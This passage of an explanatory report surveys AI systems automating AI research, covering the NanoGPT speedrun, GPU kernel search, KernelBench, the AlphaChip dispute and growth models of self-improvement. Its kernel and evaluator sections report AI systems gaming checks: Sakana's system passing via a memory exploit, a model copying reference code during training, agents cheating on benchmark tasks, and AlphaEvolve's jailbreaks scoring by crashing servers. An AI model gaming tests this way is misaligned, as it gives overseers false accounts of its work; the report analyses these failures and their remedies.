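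Critics called autoresearch a new name for AutoML, the automatic tuning of models that companies had practised for years. One commenter on the forum Hacker News argued that a conventional tuning program would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy replied that the agent learns from earlier experiments and can write any code. For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. The agent added new connections between parts of the network as well as tuning settings, and training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. It had therefore done more than tune numbers, but people had supplied the source of the new ideas. Neither side compared the agent directly with a conventional tuner.

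### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the speedrun try to train a model with 124 million weights to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent along with a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of these, all from faster code or small adjustments. For the fourth, the agent Station discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but most recent human records were no deeper. METR's example of a breakthrough, the optimizer Muon, came from a human entry.

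In July 2026, METR (2026) reported its own tests, in which agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and could each spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use. The table shows the largest changes by the two best agents and the contest maintainer's opinion of them.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the schedule and give more of it to the final stage, which uses longer texts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
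| Opus 4.8 | Make attention look back less far in that stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the schedule's end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the last layer's recent weights for the final test | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load training data more efficiently | 0.4% | Good |

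With the smaller changes included, the estimates add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for GPT-5.5. When METR timed the final programs again, the real gains were about 1.5% and 1%, because part of each estimate was luck. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were all luck and disappeared. The maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's real speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and thought most of the changes would be "less useful for helping out on other models".

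A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedules and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. About 20 of the 60 steps saved came from removing harmful parts the agent had added earlier. The agents were good at tuning and combining published ideas, but they made no progress when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new.

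People then retook the lead. A later table, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists results for 18 newer and older models. The best, Fable 5, cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726, while the human record stood at 2,600.

### Recipes at the leading laboratories

Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to use swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. The laboratories have published much less about this than the speedrun's contestants have. Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a faster kernel, not a new recipe. According to METR's summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic and METR both advise caution about such estimates, which also don't show which parts of a recipe changed or how much each change helped.

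## GPU kernels and the need for a reliable measure

Testing a training recipe means training a model, which takes minutes at best and gives a noisy result. Researchers can test a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, in seconds by comparing its output and running time with those of a trusted program. They have run many automated searches for faster kernels since 2025. Some of the results now run in production, but other apparent gains came from mistakes in the tests, and one company apologized for speedups it had announced.

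### Why the same arithmetic can be fast or slow

A GPU has a large main memory and much smaller, faster memories next to its processors. Moving data between them often takes longer than the calculations do. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second when multiplying matrices, but can move at most 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from main memory. It can therefore do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

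Fusion saves time by combining several operations in one kernel. Suppose a program adds 1 to each of a billion numbers, replaces any negative results with zero and then doubles everything. At two bytes per number, the list is 2 GB. If each step has its own kernel, each kernel reads 2 GB and writes 2 GB, so the three move 12 GB, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result. It moves only 4 GB, so it can finish in 1.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and takes only a small fraction of the time.

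Tiling, which Google's engineers used in the Gemini kernel, reduces memory traffic by reusing data. To multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a kernel that fetched a whole row and column from main memory for each entry of the answer would move 275 GB, which would take 82 milliseconds. If the kernel works on tiles of 128 × 128 entries and reuses the rows and columns it has loaded, the traffic falls 128-fold and takes 0.64 milliseconds. Sharing data between tiles reduces the traffic further, until the time is limited by the calculations, which take 0.14 milliseconds.

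The best kernel also depends on the chip. The attention kernel FlashAttention-2 lost 47% of its hardware utilization when it was moved from NVIDIA's A100 to the newer H100, and its successor for the H100 uses a different algorithm.

### Why kernels suit automated search

Kernels are short, their output is easy to compare with a reference, and a faster one can replace a slower one without changes to the rest of the program. Writing one also takes two to eight weeks of expert work for each type of chip, according to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025). Meta's advertising models run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own chip, and use more than 200 operations just to prepare their data. New generations of hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months and make much of the old tuning obsolete.

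Trying many candidates helps because their speeds can differ greatly. In *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026), two Microsoft researchers had one language model write many kernels for the same operation. The fastest attention kernel in the first round was 31 times as fast as the slowest, though for softmax, a simpler operation, the ratio was only about 1.3.

### How KernelBench tests a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) introduced a standard test with 250 tasks. In each task, a language model receives a program written in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and must write a faster program with the same output. The programs are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that the model could fuse, and 50 whole networks.

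The evaluator first runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. When Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each, every kernel passed either all of the tests or none, which suggests that five inputs are enough. The evaluator then runs each program three times to warm up the GPU and averages the time of 100 more runs. The score, fastₚ, is the share of tasks for which the new program is correct and more than p times as fast as the original. If a model solves 6 of 10 tasks, and 3 of the 6 programs are faster than PyTorch, then fast₀ is 60% and fast₁ is 30%.

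The result depends on how PyTorch runs. Its default mode carries out operations one at a time, while its compiler can fuse them automatically. OpenAI's o1 beat the default mode on 12% of the whole networks but the compiler on only 4%. On single operations, it beat the default mode on 10% and the compiler on 28%, because the compiled programs had extra overhead that mattered for small kernels.

With one attempt, the best models of early 2025 beat PyTorch's default mode on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. The table shows how fast₁ changed for DeepSeek-R1 when it had ten attempts and received different kinds of feedback.

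| Feedback | Single operations | Sequences | Whole networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Its previous program | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Program and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| Program, test results and detailed timings | 43% | 72% | 18% |

The test results, which included error messages, made the most difference, though weaker models did not always benefit from them. When R1 still failed after ten attempts at a single operation or a sequence of operations, its kernel nearly always ran without errors but gave the wrong output. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that being told the output is wrong gives a model less information than an error message does. Meta's KernelEvolve has since written correct kernels for all 250 tasks, though correct kernels are not necessarily fast.

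### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. It used language models to translate PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels, then improved the kernels by code evolution. Sakana AI reported that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and made about 75% of them faster than PyTorch's own versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

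Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels pointed out that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code. In some cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a flaw of this kind. The test runs the PyTorch program, which leaves the correct answer in memory. The new kernel calculates nothing, but the test reads its output from the same part of memory and finds the old answer there. The kernel therefore passes and seems extremely fast. Sakana had already thrown out some early results in which its system reused PyTorch's output, so the company knew about this kind of cheating before the announcement but still missed other cases.

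Sakana confirmed the exploit, said the system could also take advantage of weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, and apologized. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100%, where 100% means twice as fast, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Sakana's revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a stricter benchmark with more varied test conditions and reports kernels that still beat PyTorch in practical applications.

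### Common false gains

| False gain | How it arises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | The original program does needless work | Compare with the best existing kernel |
| Copied work | The new program calls PyTorch's own kernels | Forbid such calls and read the code |
| Reused results | The output memory already holds the answer | Keep the two programs' memory separate |
| Trivial task | The correct output hardly depends on the input | Repair or replace the task |
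| Narrow tests | The inputs are too similar, or the test tolerates large errors | Vary the inputs and tighten the tolerance |
| Timing error | The timer misses some of the work | Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer |

A weak baseline can make an ordinary improvement look impressive. One of Sakana's largest reported gains, 57-fold, was for multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a 13-fold gain on a task of this kind. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales the rows or columns of the other matrix. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this takes about 17 million multiplications, while the general method takes about 137 billion operations. The gain can be real, but a programmer could get most of it by rewriting a line of the original program.

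*Kevin* (2025) describes a model that sometimes copied the reference program during reinforcement learning instead of writing its own kernel. Its developers added strict rules to stop this.

Some KernelBench tasks were faulty. One kind required the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n probabilities. These add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and a kernel can return that constant without reading its input. METR removed 43 tasks for this and other reasons, such as outputs so small that a wrong answer fell within the permitted error. The Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the tasks it considered faulty and added random inputs with more varied patterns. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a stricter version of the test that reduces the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001.

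Other tasks were too short to time properly, because starting a kernel could take longer than the few microseconds of work it did. The lab therefore enlarged the tasks so that most take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Physical limits provide another check. No kernel can multiply the two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 in less than 0.14 milliseconds with the usual method, so a faster measured time means something is wrong. The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends reading the code of any kernel with a very high score, even when every automatic check is in place, because models keep finding new exploits.

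The problem also affects other benchmarks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports similar behaviour on tasks where models must speed up real software.

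### Kernels in production and in libraries

The strongest evidence of real gains comes from kernels that companies rely on. KernelEvolve runs continuously at Meta and writes kernels for hundreds of models. It keeps a tree of programs and uses a language model to revise the promising ones, based on test results, timings and a library of notes about each chip. The notes matter most for Meta's own MTIA chip, because public models were trained on little or no code for it. Each kernel's score is its speedup over compiled PyTorch code, or zero if its results are wrong.

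Meta reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch. Attention in the language model Llama 3.1 8B became 4.6 times as fast, and the largest gain was for a normalization step on MTIA. These figures are for single operations, so the end-to-end gains must be smaller. But a new kernel can be valuable even if it isn't especially fast. If a chip has no kernel for one step in preparing the data, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a process that has to finish within about 100 milliseconds.

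*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder baseline, kernels that experts had already optimized. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new kernels for NVIDIA's B200, a newer chip than the H100. For one stage of Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, the new kernel was on average 2.05 times as fast as the official one across six input sizes. It gave bit-for-bit identical results in the team's tests and also worked in a complete system running the Kimi K3 language model. The team submitted this and three other changes to FlashInfer, an open-source library of kernels for running language models.

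Another of these changes cut the time of a small matrix multiplication by 18% to 23% compared with FlashInfer's existing kernel, but the end-to-end gain was much smaller. In a test with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, output rose by up to 7.6% on one GPU, and on four GPUs the difference was too small to measure.

A third change seemed to make a mixture-of-experts operation 6.2 times as fast. That figure came from timing the whole library call, including the gaps between the old version's five pieces of GPU work. In GPU time alone, the new kernel was only 1.2 times as fast. Both measurements are correct, but only the first includes the benefit of starting fewer pieces of work.

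An automatically written kernel has also beaten earlier human and automated entries in open competition. The kernel, from *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), took 1.03 milliseconds on TriMul, a task from the programming community GPU Mode.

| Source | Operation | Chip | Baseline | Speedup | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelEvolve* | Various | NVIDIA, AMD, MTIA | PyTorch | 1.25–17× | In production |
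| Ye and colleagues | Kimi Delta Attention, reading the prompt | B200 | Official kernel | 2.05× | Submitted to FlashInfer |
| Ye and colleagues | Kimi Delta Attention, writing the answer | B200 | FlashInfer | 1.14× | Submitted to FlashInfer |
| Che and Peng | Grouped convolution | A100 | PyTorch | 5.7–6.7× | Used in a production model |
| Che and Peng | Linear layer, ReLU and division | A100 | PyTorch | 0.76–0.94× | Slower than the baseline |

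The gains are generally larger over PyTorch than over kernels that specialists have tuned. Search is probably most useful for operations no expert has had time to work on, as with the cache rules Google evolved for its own workloads.

### Ranking the evaluators

Kernels can be evaluated more reliably than some of the problems in which AI has searched for algorithms, and less reliably than others. The table lists the main kinds of evaluator, roughly from most to least reliable.

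| Evaluator | Cost of one check | Noise | How a search can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algebra | A fraction of a second | None | Hardly at all |
| Proof checker | Seconds to hours, after someone writes the formal proof | None | By proving something other than the intended claim |
| Timing | Seconds to minutes | Often a few per cent | By cheating the timer or the correctness test |
| Simulation | Seconds to hours | Often none | By using unrealistic features of the simulator |
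| Small-scale training | Minutes to days | Often as large as the gain | By doing well only on small models or short runs |
| Human judgement | Hours to weeks of an expert's time | Experts disagree | By looking convincing |

The order differs by column. A simulator can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, as when an early cache rule gained speed by making the simulator lose data. Human judgement is slow and inconsistent, but people found that flaw and the one in the CUDA Engineer's results. A language model can replace the human judge at much lower cost, but it has its own biases, such as GPT-4's preference for long answers in the tests of DiscoPOP.

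Noise in timing can make a search favour lucky candidates, as it does in small training runs. Individual running times in KernelBench typically vary by up to 3% from the average. If a search timed 100 equally fast kernels once each, the luckiest could seem 7% faster than the average. Averaging 100 runs of each kernel would reduce this to less than 1% if the variations were independent. It would also take 100 times as long, so Che and Peng time every candidate briefly and run longer tests only on the promising ones.

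### Evolved classifiers at Google DeepMind

Both problems appeared when Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on a task from AI safety. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted a low-compute classifier to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They used a probe, which classifies a request by reading the values inside Gemini as it processes that request. AlphaEvolve started from a standard probe design and tried about 2,500 others, scoring each by its errors on validation examples.

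On separate test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% with the original design to 2.53% with the evolved one. The improvement was real but smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues think a large early gain came partly from luck, since the same design can do better or worse depending on its random starting values. They reduced the effect of luck by training each candidate several times. Two designs by the researchers themselves had errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, too close to the evolved design's to tell which of the three was best.

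The search also made the classifier worse at catching attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The score did not measure this because the validation examples included no jailbreaks. The original classifier missed 2.4% of these attacks, an early evolved version missed 42%, and the final version missed 11%.

In a separate experiment, the team used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks for testing the classifiers. Some of the prompts were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing replies as successes. The team changed the rule to count missing replies as failures. They recommend starting with short searches and tracking measures that the search isn't optimizing.

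### Does discovery need a graded score?

Code evolution needs a reliable evaluator that can distinguish better failures from worse ones and run quickly enough to test thousands of candidates. The proofs of 2026 are a good test of whether all discovery needs such an evaluator. Lean accepts or rejects a complete proof without measuring how close a rejected proof came. Yet OpenAI's models found the exponent of matrix multiplication, an open problem for more than half a century.

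A graded score that is quick to compute is therefore not necessary for every discovery. The models probably had other guidance. A long proof consists of smaller claims that a model can check one at a time. The models' training probably also included many problems with answers that a computer could check, which would teach them to recognize promising steps. If so, the models learned from graded scores during training and applied what they had learned to a problem without such scores.

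Kernel searches offer some support for this explanation. An improvement may need several changes, and the first can make a kernel slower or introduce a bug. A search guided only by scores would drop the idea at that point. In Cao and colleagues' K-Search, a language model keeps a list of ideas, estimates how promising each one is, and gives each several attempts before judging it. With the same number of tests, the resulting kernels were 2.1 times as fast on average as those from OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve. K-Search still compares kernels by measured speed, so the model's estimates supplement the scores.

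A final check matters more for trusting a result than for finding it. For example, OpenAI's models found a faster way to multiply integers before Harvey could say whether the proof was correct. A proof checker can settle that question because the claim is mathematical, but it can't establish that a kernel will be fast on next year's chip or that an optimizer will train a better language model. Those claims depend on hardware and data, so they still need measurements, and people to look for ways a search might score well without a real improvement.

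## Judging whether a discovery matters and what the AI contributed

An algorithm can pass an honest test and still be of no practical use, as most of the record matrix methods are. A discovery matters in practice to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- It beats a strong baseline, meaning the best existing method, tuned as carefully as the new one.
- It brings an end-to-end gain, not just a faster part.
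- It still works on hardware and workloads that the search never saw.
- People go on using it after the announcement.
- It saves more than it cost, including failed searches and people's time.

The table applies these tests to the main cases. The last column is mostly judgement, because few developers report their failures or their staff's hours.

| Discovery | Strong baseline | End-to-end gain | New hardware or workloads | Continued use | Cost below saving |
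|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg rule | Beat Google's own rule | 0.7% of fleet | Later workloads | Over a year | Almost certainly |
| Gemini tiling rule | Beat experts' rule | 1% of training time | Unseen matrix shapes | Adopted | Likely |
| LLVM inlining network | Beat tuned heuristic | Programs 3–7% smaller | Yes, slightly weaker | Since about 2020 | Likely |
| AlphaDev's sorting | Ties good handwritten code | 1.7% on long lists | Three processor families | Yes, in LLVM | Very likely |
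| Meta's kernels | Beat PyTorch | Not reported | Several chips | In production | Likely |
| Lion | Roughly ties tuned AdamW | Varies | Fades in larger models | Some, at Google | Unclear |
| Evolved cache rule | Beat best known rule | Simulated only | Not shown | None | No saving yet |
| 48 multiplications | Beat 49 | None shown | Not shown | None known | No saving yet |
| Exponent of 9/4 | Beat all earlier bounds | None | Not applicable | None | No saving yet |

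By Google's own figures, the Borg rule and the inlining network come closest to passing all five tests. The theorem behind the exponent of 9/4 fails most of them but is still a major result, so the tests measure only practical value.

### Google's chip-placement dispute

People argue most about baselines, and the longest dispute concerns a Google system now called AlphaChip. Chip designers must place "macros", large blocks such as memory, among many thousands of small cells. A good layout keeps wires short and lets signals arrive on time. AlphaChip uses a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, to place macros one at a time. Another program then places the small cells. The reward depends on a "proxy cost", which is the estimated wire length plus half the density and half the congestion.

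*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an early version of Google's chip-layout system with three baselines: the academic program RePlAce, layouts that a professional design team had refined over several weeks, and simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer and fewer harmful changes as it goes on. In June 2021, Google's researchers claimed in *Nature* that their system took under six hours to match or beat human layouts on every key measure, including power, performance and area.

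In 2022 a team inside Google disagreed, arguing that well-implemented annealing did better. An internal committee found that the team's data did not support its conclusions, and Google declined to publish the team's paper. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the system that Google had not released and also found that annealing and human experts did better.

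Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego group had not tested the published method because it had skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other chip blocks. On one open design, a network without this practice took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They said the group had also used 26 programs instead of 512 to gather experience, used half as many GPUs, stopped training early and chosen older chip technologies. The three, who had helped develop AlphaChip, listed 57 AlphaChip layouts across three generations of Google's TPUs and one Google Axion processor. By their account, *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and concluded that little in it needed correcting.

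The San Diego group then tested most of these objections in the 2025 revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training, used 256 experience-gathering programs and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On the only public Google design, their AlphaChip run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's own reference of 0.787, so they had probably set it up correctly. Annealing did better than both, reaching 0.750.

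They also improved the annealing program so that it ran 80 searches at once and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. On three other designs, each in three chip technologies, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had better total timing in six. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs.

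Annealing was also far cheaper. On one of the larger designs, AlphaChip took 64 hours and annealing took 11. At the cloud prices the group quotes, that comes to about $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing.

The proxy cost may explain the mixed results. Among 30 good layouts of one design, its rank correlation with the final timing measures was below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. A method can therefore beat another on the score it optimizes but produce a slower chip.

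A commercial placement tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and never took more than two hours. Goldie and colleagues had objected to such comparisons because the version tested came out years after their method, AlphaChip, and might have built on it. But when Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried the tool's 2019 version on one design, its wires were only 4% longer than the newer version's and still shorter than AlphaChip's.

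As of November 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 claims. AlphaChip has stayed in use, and Google has put its layouts into several chips. Its use doesn't show how well annealing would have done on the same blocks, which are not public. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two commercial tools in a blind test inside Google, one by 13 to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with some ties, but licences prevent them from publishing the comparison. In the public evidence, the older methods do better on cost and wire length, and the results on timing are mixed. This evidence does not support the claim that reinforcement learning was necessary.

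### Code evolution against plain sampling

Code evolution raises a similar question, since the language model might find equally good programs without an elaborate search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple alternatives, mainly against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. All methods had the same budget, and on the mathematical problems they also had the same prompts and model family.

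| Tasks | Budget for each task | Opponent | Independent sampling did as well or better | Sampling in rounds did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 programming-contest problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine-learning contests | 24 hours | AIDE, built for such contests | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

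ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, so luck could have affected some of these counts. Its lead developer helped with the runs, which makes careless use less likely. On these small budgets, ShinkaEvolve found 402 spheres for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions and both simple methods found 438, all far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. Google did not report what AlphaEvolve's result cost.

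In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) ran a similar test on an agent that had written a useful program, DALE, which finds the short DNA patterns where proteins bind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DALE scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for the standard program STREME, and it ran 11 times as fast. The agent had followed a strict routine of hypothesis, prediction, experiment and review. Smith then registered a plan for removing parts of the routine and compared ten versions of it with repeated fresh attempts by the same model.

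Seven of the ten did no better than the best of 15 fresh attempts. After 15 rounds, the full routine averaged 0.794 on the test used for the search, while the best of 15 fresh attempts would average about 0.846 and use about a seventh as many tokens. A minimal loop, which gave the model little more than the problem and its last attempt, reached 0.890. But on separate data, the best programs from the full routine, the fresh attempts and the minimal loop scored almost the same, at 0.877, 0.876 and 0.874. Smith concludes that such agents sample, select and remix what the model already learned in training, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one problem and one model.

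*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected full recordings of 121 runs of four code-evolution systems on 16 tasks. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same program lineage. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

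The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and tuned their numerical settings with 24 trials of a conventional optimizer. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the entire run. In one case, it scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 after 100 rounds of evolution. A conventional optimizer could therefore have replaced much of the late search, but not the earlier stages that produced the programs' structure.

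Search design matters on some tasks, since K-Search outperforms OpenEvolve at writing kernels. Where plain sampling does as well as evolution, the AI has still found the program, but the credit belongs to the language model rather than the search procedure.

### The problem, the starting program and the evaluator

People usually supply three other things, and each can matter more than the search. The first is the problem and its formulation. According to Davis, the mathematicians Terence Tao, Jordan Ellenberg and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested the mathematical problems for AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of formulation on one of these problems, which asks for the lowest possible value of a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class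 of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as the original searches had.

Hints in the prompt have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square gives the best known result, suggests circles of different sizes and names a suitable optimization package. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a bare description of the problem.

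The starting program can also account for most of the result. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports breaking ten records on Packomania, an online register of the best known packings, for $27.72 in language-model fees. Claude Fable 5.1 repeatedly rewrote a program that packs circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The new records are 2.4% to 5.4% higher than the old ones, and Packomania accepted them.

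But the starting program had already broken all ten records before Sander spent anything on the model, so the old records were evidently weak baselines. The ten records rose by 2.59 altogether. The model's rewrites raised the total over 12 test sizes by only 0.59, from 59.39 to 59.98, so at least three-quarters of the improvement came from the starting program. Sander calls that program simple but doesn't say whether a person wrote it. The first five rounds of rewriting cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the total, and the last nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. The system set no record for 26 circles, a size that several earlier AI searches had worked on.

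The third contribution is the evaluator. Smith's agent once went 49 runs without improvement. Smith found that its artificial test data predicted performance on real DNA poorly, and that the software was deleting detailed results before the agent could read them. After Smith fixed both problems and rewrote the agent's instructions, the next 11 experiments raised the score on real data from 0.312 to 0.709. Smith suspects that access to the detailed results helped most.

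Human research has the same division of labour. A supervisor may choose a student's problem, supply last year's program and explain how to test a new one, and the student still gets credit for the solution. The fact that people prepared the task therefore doesn't mean that the AI contributed nothing, since the same standard would imply that few scientists have discovered anything.

Separating the AI's contribution from the human one is still useful because it helps predict what a search will do on the next problem. A company that buys access to a code-evolution system gets the search but not the mathematician who found the right formulation. A good student would question a badly posed problem or a faulty test, whereas most code-evolution systems keep both fixed. Researchers can also measure each contribution by rerunning the search with a different prompt, starting program or evaluator, whereas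 they can seldom repeat a student's work under different conditions.

The model's share of the credit also varies from case to case. For the 9/4 exponent, people supplied the question and decades of published work, but apparently no starting program or graded score, so the model deserves more of the credit than it does for the circle packings.

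## Whether the gains compound into faster AI progress

If discoveries that improve AI help AI systems find further improvements, each round of progress could be faster than the last. A discovery can also be useful in practice without making the next one easier to find. For example, the scheduling rule for Borg frees 0.7% of Google's computing capacity whether or not anyone improves on it.

### Adding, multiplying and compounding

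Gains add up when they come from separate parts of the same job. If engineers save one day on each of ten steps in a 100-day training run, the run takes 90 days. If each gain instead cuts 1% of the time left after the earlier ones, the gains multiply, and ten of them leave 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 of the original time, a saving of about 9.6%.

Gains compound when they make the next gains easier or faster to find. Suppose the first 1% cut takes a year of work and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten cuts then take 6.5 years instead of 10.

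Gains can multiply to a large total without making later progress faster. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Hardware improving at the traditional rate would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period, for a combined gain of about 480 times. But a steady doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months would produce the same 44-fold gain, so the total doesn't show that progress was speeding up.

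The 44-fold figure measures algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency has recently grown about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation. Ten successive 1% cuts in the computation needed would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.106, which is about three weeks' growth at that rate. A year's growth would take about 178 such cuts, or about one every two days.

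### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

- A is algorithmic efficiency, with today's level set at 1.
- R is research input, which combines people, AI systems and the computing they use for experiments.
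- λ (lambda) determines how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the input doubles the growth rate.
- β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and R stays the same, the growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.
- c is a constant that sets the starting speed.

With a fixed R and a positive β, growth slows. If better algorithms produce better AI researchers, so that R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months.

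| λ | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

All three rows include a feedback loop, but growth accelerates only in the first. There, the doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. That is impossible, so some factor missing from the model would have to slow growth before then.

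### Estimates of the ratio

Growth accelerates only if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from past growth. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the extra research input must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency (A) divided by that of research input (R). Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1.

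Small changes in these assumptions change the answer. If research input triples every year, the ratio is 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 1.6 when it grows sixfold and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process.

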